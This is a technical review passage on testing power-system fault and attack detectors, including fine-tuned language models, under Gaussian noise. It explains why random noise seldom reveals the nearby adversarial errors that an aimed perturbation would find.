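*Data-driven Protection of Transformers, Phase Angle Regulators, and Transmission Lines* (2023) added white Gaussian noise to both the training and the test cases of a fault detector. Accuracy was 99.4% without noise and 93.8% at 10 dB, the latter an average of 90.4% and 97.2% for the two classes, internal faults and other disturbances. The lower figure evidently belongs to internal faults, because errors on them grew with the noise, while errors on other disturbances hardly changed between 30 and 10 dB. The detector therefore missed nearly one internal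 fault in ten at 10 dB, even though it had trained on noise of that strength.

Retraining can also change the training settings as well as the data. *Real-time Faulted Line Localization and PMU Placement in Power Systems* lowered a decay coefficient in its training procedure from 0.9 to 0.7 for its noisy experiments. A utility could do the same only if it knew about the noise in advance.

*Robust Fault Detection and Classification in Power Systems* (2026) uses "robustness" to mean tolerance of noise in the training data. It reports that, of six kinds of model trained on what it calls 2–5% noisy data, a random forest and a support vector machine lost hardly any accuracy. If the percentages are noise amplitudes relative to the signal, they correspond to SNRs of about 34 to 26 dB. They could also mean that 2% to 5% of the examples were noisy, which would be a much milder test. In either case,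 the result shows how well the models learn from noisy data, and a model that learns well from such data may still fail when the noise changes after training.

Some papers do not make clear whether the classifier was retrained for each noise level. In *Classification of Power Quality Disturbances Using Resnet with Channel Attention Mechanism*, Pan, Nie and colleagues (2024) report 99.9% accuracy without noise and 96.5% at 20 dB for 18 classes, but do not say whether they trained a new network for each level. One class, an interruption combined with harmonics, scored 97.3% at 20 dB but only 91.3% at 40 dB, where the noise is weaker. With 300 test signals per class, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Separately trained networks would easily explain it, although noise can also raise one class's score in a frozen network by pushing predictions towards that class. In *A Machine Learning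 Based Classification Approach for Power Quality Disturbances*, Hafiz and Shahnaz (2019) report that accuracy fell from 99% to 93% at 40 dB. They write that they trained and then tested their classifier after adding the noise, which suggests retraining. If so, their features are sensitive even to noise at 1% of the signal's amplitude, since accuracy fell six points although the classifier was trained on that noise.

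### Thirteen relay detectors

Saber and colleagues trained 13 detectors on noise-free data and tested them, without retraining, at 45, 40, 35 and 30 dB. They used 80% of the roughly 50,000 simulated samples for training and the rest for testing. The simulated faults are short circuits involving one, two or three phases. The attacks inject arbitrary currents, replay recorded fault data, or manipulate the transformer's tap settings to create a false difference between its two sides.

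Three of the detectors are language models that take the currents as text input: DistilBERT, GPT-2 and a version of DistilBERT trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves most of the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. The other ten detectors take the currents as numbers. They include a convolutional neural network (CNN) and two recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU, which process the samples in time order. All figures in the table are percentages.

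| Detector | Attacks caught, no noise | Accuracy, no noise | 45 dB | 40 dB | 35 dB | 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 97.62 | 99.84 | 99.52 | 98.79 | 96.19 | 89.61 |
| GPT-2 | 97.06 | 99.80 | 99.74 | 99.68 | 99.33 | 97.82 |
| DistilBERT with LoRA | 92.31 | 99.49 | 99.47 | 99.43 | 99.42 | 99.23 |
| CNN | 96.48 | 99.74 | 99.74 | 99.73 | 99.73 | 99.73 |
| LSTM | 94.35 | 99.58 | 99.58 | 99.57 | 99.57 | 99.57 |
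| GRU | 96.98 | 99.78 | 99.77 | 99.77 | 99.77 | 99.77 |
| Random forest | 95.73 | 99.68 | 99.70 | 99.70 | 99.68 | 99.68 |
| Decision tree | 93.59 | 98.56 | 97.92 | 95.93 | 91.62 | 83.85 |
| Support vector machine | 92.34 | 99.43 | 99.43 | 99.43 | 99.43 | 99.42 |
| XGBoost | 94.85 | 99.62 | 99.59 | 99.56 | 99.53 | 99.39 |
| Logistic regression | 68.22 | 97.64 | 97.63 | 97.63 | 97.63 | 97.63 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 95.60 | 99.66 | 99.67 | 99.67 | 99.66 | 99.66 |
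| Naive Bayes | 69.85 | 85.05 | 85.06 | 85.05 | 85.00 | 85.00 |

DistilBERT had the highest accuracy without noise and ranked eleventh of the 13 detectors at 30 dB. For eight detectors, accuracy changed by no more than 0.05 percentage points between clean data and 30 dB. On a test set of about 10,000 samples, the GRU's drop of 0.01 points is roughly one extra error.

The decision tree's accuracy probably collapsed because a tree compares one measurement at a time with a fixed threshold, so noise on a single sample can send the decision down the wrong branch. The random forest takes a vote among many trees that use different measurements and thresholds, and its accuracy did not change.

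DistilBERT's drop is harder to explain, because text input alone can't be the cause. GPT-2 also receives the currents as text and lost only two points, and the LoRA version, which has the same underlying network as DistilBERT, lost 0.26. Small changes in a current alter the digits in the text, which could cause errors in a model trained on exact numbers, but how DistilBERT was fine-tuned probably matters too. Saber and colleagues used one fixed random seed throughout, so the weakness might also be specific to that training run.

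They call the loss at 30 dB slight and suggest using high-precision instruments to avoid it. They consider 40 to 45 dB realistic for modern substations with such equipment. However, Frigo and colleagues measured about 35 dB at their Lausanne substation, although on voltages rather than currents. At 35 dB, DistilBERT was already less accurate than logistic regression.

### What the accuracy figures imply about missed attacks and blocked trips

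The noise results give only accuracy, but the clean results allow some conclusions about the kinds of error. The figures in this subsection are calculations from the published tables, not results that Saber and colleagues report.

Let $p$ be the share of attacks in the test set, $d$ the share of attacks that the detector catches, and $q$ the share of genuine faults that it correctly labels as faults. Then

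$$\text{accuracy}=p\,d+(1-p)\,q.$$

Eleven of the detectors have $q=100\%$ on clean data, so all their errors are missed attacks and $p=(1-\text{accuracy})/(1-d)$. For logistic regression, $p$ is $2.36/31.78$, or 7.4%. The eleven values of $p$ range from 6.6% to 7.7%, consistent with the earlier estimate of about 7%.

The other two rows can't be used as printed. For naive Bayes, the published accuracy of 85.05% is higher than both $d$ (69.85%) and $q$ (78.06%), which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. The printed $q$ is probably a copying error, since it equals the model's average recall over both classes. That average implies a $q$ of 86.3%, which gives an attack share of 7.4%, in agreement with the other models. At that share, the decision tree's published $d$ and $q$ would give an accuracy of about 99.3%, but its published accuracy is 98.56%.

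With attacks at 7%, a detector that labelled everything a fault would be about 93% accurate. DistilBERT's accuracy at 30 dB is lower, at 89.61%. Missed attacks can account for at most about seven of its 10.4 percentage points of error, so it must also label some genuine faults as attacks. It mislabels at least about 3% of faults, and about 11% if it still catches every attack. These mistakes could block needed trips. By the same reasoning, the decision tree mislabels at least 9% of genuine faults at 30 dB.

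DistilBERT's accuracy of 96.19% at 35 dB could mean that it misses more than half of the attacks but labels every fault correctly, or that it catches every attack but mislabels about 4% of the faults. A utility would respond very differently to these two failures. Publishing the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at every SNR would distinguish them.

Logistic regression has an accuracy of 97.63% at every noise level, but it misses about 32% of attacks even on clean data. Its constant accuracy shows only that noise did not make it much worse overall.

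### Delayed signals and reworded prompts

Saber and colleagues also tested the frozen models on an attack that was not in the training data. The attack delays the measurements from the transformer's output side by 1 millisecond and then injects currents that imitate a fault. At 60 Hz, this delay is a phase shift of 21.6 degrees. Even on a healthy transformer with equal currents on both sides, the delay would create an apparent difference of $2\sin(10.8^\circ)$, or about 37% of the current.

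The change in the signals is therefore more than ten times as large as noise at 30 dB, yet most detectors' detection rates changed little. DistilBERT's rate went from 97.62% to 97.20%, the CNN's stayed at 96.48%, and the GRU's rose from 96.98% to 97.24%. The decision tree's rate fell from 93.59% to 88.82%, and XGBoost's fell from 94.85% to 91.33%. Noise alone had hardly affected XGBoost, so tolerance of noise did not reliably predict tolerance of the combined attack.

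Saber and colleagues fixed the attack in advance and used it against every model, without searching for the change that would fool each one. Their "worst-case scenario" therefore does not measure the worst case $W(x)$ defined earlier. They also report only the share of attacks caught. A detector that labeled every unfamiliar input an attack would do very well on this test but would block genuine trips when noise appeared. DistilBERT's results fit that pattern but don't prove it without its false-alarm rates.

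Another test changed the text around the numbers in the prompt. The first version shortened the descriptions, the second alternated input-side and output-side currents, and the third removed the labels for phase and side. DistilBERT's detection rate fell from 97.62% to 95.51% with the shorter descriptions and to 94.56% with each of the other two versions. GPT-2's fell from 97.06% to between 95.8% and 96%. The LoRA version's original rate was 92.31%, and its rates with the changed prompts ranged from 87.99% without the labels to 92.56%.

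The LoRA version lost 4.3 points without the labels, and the share of attacks that DistilBERT missed rose from 2.4% to 5.4%, although Saber and colleagues describe the changes as within 1% to 2% and conclude that the models are robust to wording. DistilBERT's accuracy fell by only 0.21 points, again because attacks are rare. It is unclear from the paper whether the models were fine-tuned again for each wording, so the results may not apply to frozen models.

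The paper acknowledges that an attacker could craft inputs that make the language model accept malicious data as genuine. It suggests input checks, an isolated substation network, and adversarial training, which adds adversarial perturbations to the training data. It leaves designing and testing adversarially robust models to future work.

### A clean-trained classifier and an augmented one

Chen and colleagues found a much steeper loss. They trained their network on 12,960 noise-free waveforms and did not retrain it before testing it on noisy ones. Its accuracy fell from 98.3% on clean data to 50.3% at 30 dB, 30.0% at 20 dB and 12.4% at 10 dB. A classifier that always named the same disturbance would score about 6.7% if the 15 disturbances in the test were equally common.

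Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with background harmonics as well as noise. The harmonics had 5% and 3% of the main wave's amplitude, and the classifier was not meant to identify them as a disturbance. Accuracy fell further to 46.0% at 30 dB and 27.9% at 20 dB, and barely changed at 10 dB. They did not test harmonics without noise, so the small additional loss doesn't show that harmonics alone would be harmless.

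The network's structure may explain why noise at 30 dB was enough to halve its accuracy. Its filters each cover three neighbouring values, and its last pooling step keeps only each filter's strongest response across the whole waveform. On a clean wave, a strong response to a brief kink may indicate a spike or a notch. At 30 dB, the largest of 640 noise values is typically about 7% of the wave's amplitude, so the strongest response could easily come from the noise. The paper does not report which classes the network confused, so this explanation is untested.

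Signals like Chen's still contain enough information at 20 dB for a classifier to identify them if its training prepares it for the noise. Velichkovska and colleagues used signals with the same length and sampling rate as Chen's. Their XGBoost model, trained at 20 dB, identified 98% of their signals at 20 dB, while Chen's network, trained on clean signals, identified 30% of Chen's. The classes, features and models also differ, so the 68-point gap does not measure the effect of training alone.

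Chen and colleagues present the experiment as an analysis of how the classifier fails. They expect reliable use in the field to require noise-augmented training, which they did not attempt. They also tested two clean-trained networks on recordings of two real voltage sags, and both networks classified both sags correctly. But they first filtered the recordings and reduced the sampling rate from 20 kHz to 3.2 kHz, which would remove about 84% of the power of any white noise. Two recordings are also too few to estimate accuracy in the field.

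*Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* used noise augmentation. The researchers started with 2,100 simulated signals from an aircraft power system, 100 for each of 21 classes. They created 63,000 altered versions by inverting, scaling and stretching the signals and by adding white and coloured noise, then produced another 8,400 with a generative network. The classifier is a small neural network that receives each signal as a spectrogram, an image of how its frequencies change over time.

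Accuracy was 96.94% on the original test set and 96.93% after the researchers added noise at 20 dB. It fell to 96.04% at 10 dB, 92.74% at 5 dB and 71.26% at 0 dB. The original test signals already included augmentation noise, so the total noise was somewhat stronger than these levels indicate. The paper does not give the strength of the noise used in training, so it is unclear which of the test levels went beyond what the classifier had been trained on.

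The spectrogram probably helps too. Each column combines 64 samples, which gives the network some of the benefit of averaging without any training. A wave whose frequency exactly matches one of the spectrogram's can gain up to 15 dB relative to the noise at that frequency.

### Why these results do not form a ranking

| | DistilBERT | Power-quality network | Aircraft network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Saber and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* |
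| Noise in training | None | None | White and coloured |
| Possible answers | 2 | 16 | 21 |
| Accuracy of the best constant answer | about 93% | about 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Accuracy without added test noise | 99.84% | 98.3% | 96.94% |
| 30 dB | 89.61% | 50.3% | not tested |
| 20 dB | not tested | 30.0% | 96.93% |
| 10 dB | not tested | 12.4% | 96.04% |
| 0 dB | not tested | not tested | 71.26% |

At 10 dB, the aircraft network scored almost 84 points higher than the power-quality network. Noise augmentation probably explains much of the gap, but the networks also differ in their inputs, classes and amount of training data. Some classes are much easier to separate than others. For example, a complete interruption remains obvious under strong noise, while a brief notch can disappear in it. The aircraft study also created its altered signals before dividing them into training and test sets, so the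 training data may have included signals very similar to those in the test set.

Accuracy scores are not directly comparable across columns. DistilBERT's 89.61% is lower than the accuracy of always predicting the same class, while the aircraft network's 71.26% is far higher than that baseline on its own data. Subtracting each baseline would not make the scores comparable, because it would not correct for how hard the classes are to distinguish.

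To isolate the effect of augmentation, researchers would need to train two copies of the same network on the same signals, adding noise for only one copy, and test both on the same noisy data. Neither study reports this comparison.

Researchers often rank classifiers using results from different papers. Pan and colleagues compare their score of 96.5% at 20 dB with other papers' results for 6 to 21 disturbance classes, and conclude that their method outperforms all the others. One network in their table scored 96.7% at 20 dB, though on only six classes. The comparison does not show which classifier tolerates noise better, because the signals, the classes and possibly the training differ from paper to paper.

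A comparison within one study is more reliable when every model is tested on the same signals. The differences between Saber's detectors are therefore more informative than any difference between DistilBERT and the aircraft network, although they still depend on one training run per model.

### A test too mild to fail

The test noise can also be too weak to challenge any classifier. Basumallik (2019), in *Voltage Quality Time Series Classification using Convolutional Neural Network*, tested four networks for robustness to measurement noise at an SNR of 80 dB, where the noise is only 0.01% of the signal. Even an ideal 12-bit digitiser produces more error than that, because rounding limits its SNR to about 74 dB. The noise measured at the Lausanne substation was about 180 times as strong as the test noise.

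| Network | Original signals | 80 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 99.83% | 99.67% |
| Two layers | 99.52% | 98.83% |
| One layer, 200 filters | 99.81% | 99.72% |
| One layer, 400 filters | 99.79% | 99.75% |

The three-layer network's accuracy fell by 0.16 points, which is equivalent to one of the 600 signals in the paper's confusion matrix. Basumallik also plots training accuracy for the noisy signals, which suggests that the networks were retrained on them. These results do not show whether the network tolerates strong noise or would collapse at 30 dB, as Chen's did.

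Basumallik's summary table includes this weak test in a comparison of the CNN with classifiers from other papers. The table lists the CNN as tested with noise but gives no SNR, and the 99.83% accuracy it reports is for the original signals.

A sweep over several SNRs avoids this problem if it includes realistic noise and continues until at least some models begin to fail. At 45 dB, 12 of Saber's 13 detectors scored between 97.6% and 99.8%, and their noise tolerance differed much more clearly at 35 and 30 dB. Eight detectors hardly changed, and even 30 dB was too mild to show where they would begin to fail.

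### What the frozen test does well

The frozen test is fast because it requires no training. Saber and colleagues found that DistilBERT took an average of 5.39 milliseconds per sample on a workstation. At that speed, testing 10,000 samples at four noise levels takes under four minutes. Fine-tuning the model once took about an hour on a much more powerful processor, so retraining it at each of the four levels would take about four hours.

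A Gaussian noise test is easy to repeat. If the researchers publish the test data, the noise formula and the random seed, another laboratory can generate identical noisy signals. Unlike the result of an adversarial attack, the result does not depend on the tester's skill at searching for errors. The tester needs only the model's outputs, so the same procedure works for a decision tree, a recurrent network and a language model.

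This kind of test is most useful when it shows where a model fails. On clean data, DistilBERT was just 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the GRU, but an engineer choosing by accuracy would have picked it. At 30 dB, the GRU was ten percentage points more accurate, and DistilBERT was mislabelling genuine faults.

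## Why random noise seldom finds the nearest error

In the tests by Saber and colleagues, noise at 30 dB lowered the GRU's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Its decision boundary could still lie close to its inputs, because noise can leave nearly every answer unchanged even when a much smaller change, aimed at the boundary, would reach it. The reason is geometric and is easiest to see when the boundary is flat.

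### Noise near a flat boundary

Consider a linear classifier with two classes and an input of $d$ numbers with margin $r$. Let $u$ be the vector of length 1 that points from the input straight at the boundary. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the answer if it carries the input at least $r$ in that direction, so only the component $u^\top\delta$ matters. For white Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, this component is a weighted sum of independent normal values:

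$$u^\top\delta=\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_i\delta_i,\qquad \operatorname{var}(u^\top\delta)=\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_i^2=\sigma^2.$$

The squares sum to 1 because $u$ has length 1. The component is therefore normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and

$$\Pr[\text{the answer changes}]=\Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal value falls below $z$.

The length of the noise vector depends on the dimension $d$, which does not appear in this formula. Noise typically moves the input by about $\sigma\sqrt d$ in total, but only by about $\sigma$ towards or away from the boundary. Nearly all of the movement is parallel to the boundary and does not affect the answer.

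The relay detectors take 192 numbers, so the noise has a typical length of $\sqrt{192}\,\sigma$, or about $13.9\sigma$. Suppose an input has a margin of $4\sigma$ when $\sigma$ is set for 30 dB. The noise then changes the answer with probability $\Phi(-4)$, or about 3 times in 100,000. A test of 10,000 such inputs, with one draw of noise for each, would show no change about 73% of the time. A perturbation of length $4\sigma$ along $u$ reaches the boundary every time. It is less than a third as long as the noise, and its SNR, calculated the same way, is 40.8 dB. In RMS terms, the noise is 3.2% of the signal and this perturbation is 0.9%.

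The general gap between the two, in decibels, is

$$20\log_{10}\frac{\sigma\sqrt d}{r}=10\log_{10}d-20\log_{10}\frac{r}{\sigma}.$$

The gap doesn't depend on how the tester calculated the signal's power, because that power cancels out. The table gives the gap for the relay detectors' 192 numbers, a 640-sample waveform, and the 3,072 numbers that Oelhaf and colleagues used for fault classification.

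| Margin | Noisy copies with a changed answer | Gap, $d=192$ | Gap, $d=640$ | Gap, $d=3{,}072$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | 15.9% | 22.8 dB | 28.1 dB | 34.9 dB |
| $2\sigma$ | 2.3% | 16.8 dB | 22.0 dB | 28.9 dB |
| $3\sigma$ | 0.13% | 13.3 dB | 18.5 dB | 25.3 dB |
| $4\sigma$ | 0.003% | 10.8 dB | 16.0 dB | 22.8 dB |
| $6\sigma$ | about 1 in a billion | 7.3 dB | 12.5 dB | 19.3 dB |

On a 230 V supply with 640 samples, the noise at 30 dB has an RMS value of 7.3 V. An aimed change of only 1.2 V RMS would move an input with a margin of $4\sigma$ to the boundary. These margins are assumptions, because a noise test does not measure them. Only an attack on the detector itself could show how close its boundary is.

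Even when the margin equals the length of the noise, the noise almost never crosses the boundary, because it would have to point almost exactly toward the nearest point on the boundary. For an input of 192 numbers, the probability is below $10^{-43}$.

An adversarial perturbation can be easy to notice even when the SNR is high. If the classifier depends on a single sample, the whole perturbation falls on that sample as a spike of $4\sigma$, which a simple outlier check might catch.

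### Sampling rate and spectrum

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that the chance of crossing a flat boundary falls exponentially with the dimension. This seems to contradict a formula without $d$ in it, but they hold the length of the noise fixed. For noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius $R$, their bound on the probability is

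$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

With $R$ fixed, the noise on each number shrinks as $d$ grows. For the relay example, with $r=4\sigma$ and $R=\sigma\sqrt{192}$, the bound is 12 in 100,000, and the Gaussian figure of 3 in 100,000 falls within it.

Power engineers usually fix the SNR instead, so a higher sampling rate can make a detector look much more robust in the noise test even though the worst case has not changed relative to the signal. Suppose a relay samples its currents at 6,400 Hz instead of 1,600 Hz, and the detector averages the additional samples. The norm of the signal vector and the margin both double, but $\sigma$ stays the same. The ratio $r/\sigma$ rises from 4 to 8, and the chance that noise at 30 dB changes the answer falls from 3 in 100,000 to less than 1 in a trillion. The smallest successful attack still has an SNR of 40.8 dB.

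Something similar happens when a detector uses only part of the spectrum. A window of 32 samples at 1,600 Hz lasts 20 milliseconds and resolves frequencies in steps of 50 Hz, from 0 to 800 Hz. Suppose a linear detector uses only the content at 0, 50, 100 and 150 Hz. For each current, this content has seven dimensions: one for the constant part and two (a sine and a cosine) for each of the other three frequencies. With six currents, the detector uses 42 of the 192 dimensions.

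In a test with white noise, 78% of the noise power falls at frequencies that don't affect the detector, whereas an attacker can put the entire perturbation inside the detector's band. This accounts for 6.6 dB of the 10.8 dB gap at a margin of $4\sigma$. The other 4.2 dB comes from noise inside the band that points in the wrong direction.

A tester can change this by shaping the noise. If the noise has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how its values vary together, the variance of its component along $u$ is $u^\top\Sigma u$. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, work out the consequences. They scale $\Sigma$ so that its diagonal sums to 1, and ask how much longer than the margin the noise must be to change the answer with a chosen probability. Up to a constant that depends on that probability, the factor is

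$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2}{\lVert\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\rVert_2},$$

where $w$ holds the classifier's weights. For white noise this is $\sqrt d$. If the noise has the same total power but occupies only the 42 dimensions that the detector uses, evenly, the factor falls from 13.9 to 6.5. At a margin of $4\sigma$, the share of changed answers then rises from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 100, although the label still reads 30 dB. If all the noise lay along $u$, the factor would be 1, and the tester would in effect be carrying out the attack at a random strength.

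Franceschi and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat around its closest point to the input. To test it, they added Gaussian noise only to the brightest pixels of 30,000 photographs and measured how much noise made a deep image network, VGG-19, change its answer 15% of the time. The theory predicted that this noise would be larger than the smallest perturbation that causes an error by a factor between half and twice $\sqrt d$. Most results agreed, but images with large bright areas could need more noise than predicted. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that bright pixels often belong to the background, so the noise did not fall in typical directions relative to the boundary. Noise directions may also be atypical relative to a grid detector's boundary, since faults concentrate their energy in particular frequencies and phases.

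### An attacker who can search only some directions

Fawzi and colleagues proved the $\sqrt d$ gap for linear classifiers in their 2015 paper. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) then studied the cases between pure noise and a full attack. In their semi-random setting, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's output within a random $m$-dimensional subspace. The attacker can move only along one random line when $m=1$ and is unrestricted when $m=d$.

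Their first theorem covers linear classifiers with any number of classes. It shows that the attacker needs a perturbation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac dm}\times\text{the margin}.$$

With two classes and at least 250 dimensions, this estimate is accurate to within about 15% in at least 70% of random subspaces. The distance to the boundary along a single random line is much less predictable. If the boundary is flat, half of all lines reach it within $1.5\sqrt d$ margins, but one in twenty must extend more than $16\sqrt d$ margins.

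An attacker who controls only part of the input may still need only a small perturbation, because its required size grows with the square root of the ratio of total to controlled dimensions. With control of 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation must be ten times the margin, which may still be small. Suppose an attacker can alter only one of the relay's six currents, and a linear detector gives all six equal weight. The required perturbation grows by a factor of $\sqrt6$, or 7.8 dB. At a margin of $4\sigma$, this gives an SNR of 33 dB over the whole input, so the perturbation is still 3 dB weaker than random noise that almost never causes an error. If the detector relied mainly on another current, the attacker would need a larger change.

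Fawzi and colleagues also tried a non-random subspace built from shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It had less than 1% of an image's dimensions. Combinations of these words made a network misclassify a photograph without visibly altering it.

### Curved boundaries

Because noise moves an input so far sideways, a slight bend in the boundary can matter. Suppose the relay detector's answer is right only inside a ball of radius $26\sigma$, and the input lies $22\sigma$ from the centre. The margin is $4\sigma$, as before. Noise adds about $192\sigma^2$ to the squared distance from the centre, and

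$$22^2+192=676=26^2.$$

The average squared distance is therefore exactly at the boundary, and about half of the noisy copies fall outside it. If the boundary were flat and at the same distance, only 3 in 100,000 would cross it.

If the boundary curves the other way, so that the error region is the ball, noise causes errors less often than with a flat boundary at the same distance. Fewer than one in a billion noisy copies would land in a ball of radius $26\sigma$ whose surface is $4\sigma$ from the input. Working out the margin from the error rate under noise therefore requires some knowledge of the boundary's shape.

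The second theorem of Fawzi and colleagues extends the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule to smooth boundaries that are flat enough. They define curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary from one side without crossing it. The curvature $\kappa$ of the whole boundary is the inverse of the smallest such radius, taken over both sides and all points. The condition is

$$\kappa\,r\le\frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\,\frac md,$$

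where $\zeta_2$ depends on $m$ and on how certain the result must be. For 48 random dimensions out of 192, and a guarantee that holds in at least 80% of cases, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 39 times the margin. For a single random line, the same guarantee requires more than a million margins. Few real classifiers could be shown to satisfy that, so for pure noise the theorem is mostly useful as an explanation.

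The rule held in experiments well beyond the conditions the proof covers. Fawzi and colleagues tested four image networks on 1,000 images each, searching random subspaces containing 1% to 100% of the dimensions. At 1%, the rule predicts that the distance to the decision boundary within the subspace is ten times the margin, and the measured average was 10.4 to 11 times for all four networks. Cross-sections along random directions showed nearly flat boundaries, except where several classes meet. The margins were estimated with an attack algorithm, so the true margins may be somewhat smaller.

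Other measurements depart further from the flat picture. Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to tell apart pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. Their attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each image on which it had succeeded. When the perturbations were up to twice as long as the successful attack, at least one changed the answer for only 0.17% of these images. The share was 2.6% at up to five times the length and 41% at up to ten times.

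The first two figures show how easily noise misses a nearby error. The last, however, is far higher than expected if the boundary was flat and the attack found its nearest point. Under those conditions, 2,000 draws at ten times the length would succeed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 images. Either the attack often missed the nearest point, so the real margin was shorter, or the boundary was close in many directions.

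Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence for the second explanation in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They searched for the closest boundary point around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, then repeated the search perpendicular to all the directions already found until they had 50 directions per image. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine such directions, because only nine flat boundaries separate the correct class from the others. In an ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.25 in the best direction reduced accuracy from 95% to 2%, and one of the same length in the tenth direction alone reduced it to 10%. Random mixtures of the directions also tended to reach the boundary at similar distances.

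If the boundary is about equally close in every direction of a $k$-dimensional subspace, noise begins to cross it when $\sigma\sqrt k$ is about equal to the margin. The noise is then $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as long as the margin. For $k=50$ and $d=3{,}072$, this factor is about 8 instead of 55, which could explain why Sutton's perturbations succeeded so often at ten times the margin. However, the two studies used different networks, and the older networks tested by Fawzi and colleagues showed no such effect. Paiton and colleagues also found much stronger curvature in their attack directions than in random ones, so a boundary that looks flat in random cross-sections can still bend sharply in the directions an attacker would use.

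### Decision trees and forests

A decision tree's boundary is made of flat pieces that meet at right angles, and no gradient leads towards the nearest piece. Suppose an input lies $2\sigma$ from each of ten thresholds, on ten different measurements, and crossing any of them changes the answer. Noise then causes an error 21% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a single flat boundary at the same distance. Noise reveals this kind of weakness fairly well, as it did with Saber's decision tree.

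A random forest is harder to judge. The noise did not affect Saber's forest, but an attacker can choose changes that cross several thresholds at once and so mislead many trees together. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) found the nearest error exactly by writing the trees' comparisons as an integer program. From tests on handwritten digits, they concluded that both random forests and boosted trees, which include XGBoost, are "extremely susceptible" to such changes.

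If the solver finishes, this exact search proves that no smaller error exists and so gives the margin itself, whereas most attacks on neural networks give only an upper limit. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) used the same method to evaluate boosted trees trained to resist attacks. On average, the smallest successful change, measured by the L-infinity norm, was 2.78 times as large as for ordinary boosted trees. A utility could run the same search on a forest that protects a relay, although the time needed may grow quickly with the number of trees.

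### Errors in places that noise almost never reaches

In the flat case, noise at least finds errors that are closer than about $\sigma$. Even this is not guaranteed in general. Suppose a detector $g$ is correct on every input and on practically all noisy copies. Build a second detector $h$ that gives the opposite answer to $g$ whenever

$$\operatorname{frac}\!\left(\frac{u^\top x}{\lambda}\right)<\eta,$$

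and otherwise agrees with it. Here frac means the part after the decimal point, $u$ is any vector of length 1, and $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are small numbers. The errors of $h$ form thin parallel sheets, a distance $\lambda$ apart, each with a thickness of $\eta\lambda$.

Let $\lambda=\sigma/10$ and $\eta=1/100{,}000$. The noise moves an input across many sheets, so its final position relative to them is practically uniform. Whatever the input, it lands inside a sheet once in 100,000 draws on average. A test with 10,000 noisy inputs would show no errors about 90% of the time, even though no input is more than $0.05\sigma$ from an error. For an input of 192 numbers and noise at 30 dB, a perturbation with an SNR of about 79 dB would be enough to cause an error.

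An attack that follows gradients would also fail against $h$, because nothing near an input indicates where the sheets are, although someone who knew the rule could find an error immediately. The example therefore proves that a classifier can have excellent results under noise and still have an error next to every input, but it is little evidence of how trained detectors behave.

In the networks that Paiton and colleagues measured, the decision boundary stays close to the input across large, continuous regions. For those networks, this contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' original suggestion that adversarial examples might lie in thin, isolated pockets. An attacker can find errors in large regions more easily than in such pockets, but random noise can still miss them because most of the noise vector's length lies in directions that don't lead to the error.

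### Why the boundary is close in the first place

High dimension explains why noise misses a nearby boundary, but not why the boundary is nearby. An example from the 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues suggests one reason. The task is to tell images with one vertical line from images with one horizontal line. Every pixel also carries a faint offset, $+a$ in the first class and $-a$ in the second. A linear classifier that ignores the line and adds up the pixels makes no mistakes on clean images, but its margin is only $a\sqrt d$.

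For 32-by-32 images with line pixels near 1 and an offset of 0.001, the margin is 0.032. Turning a vertical line into a horizontal one takes a change of length 7.9, about 250 times the margin. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.008 per pixel would change the answer only 3 times in 100,000, so the classifier would pass a noise test at that level too. A fault detector could make the same mistake if its training simulator left a tiny constant offset in one class of signals.

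High dimension does not force every accurate classifier to have nearby errors. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated that the best possible CIFAR-10 classifier might fail on as few as 6.3% of images if an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Existing classifiers fail on far more. The study concludes that the geometry of the data is not an important cause of their vulnerability.

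The way a network is trained makes a large difference. Paiton and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture and the same 3,072 inputs. Under attacks of length 0.5, the ordinary network had 0% accuracy, while the one trained on adversarial perturbations had 65%. The second network's boundary was also flatter and farther away, but its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, about 91% compared with 95%.

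## What a noise test can prove about the worst case

A noise test can prove that a detector is vulnerable but not that it is safe. If the detector misclassifies one noisy copy of an input, the noise in that copy is a harmful perturbation, so $W(x)=0$ for every budget at least that large. If the detector classifies every copy correctly, harmful perturbations of the same size may still exist, and the test shows only that they are rare under that noise.

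Accuracy under noise is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. For a perturbation budget that includes noise at 30 dB, the bound is about 50% for Chen's power-quality network and 99.77% for the GRU of Saber and colleagues. The GRU's actual worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 99.77%.

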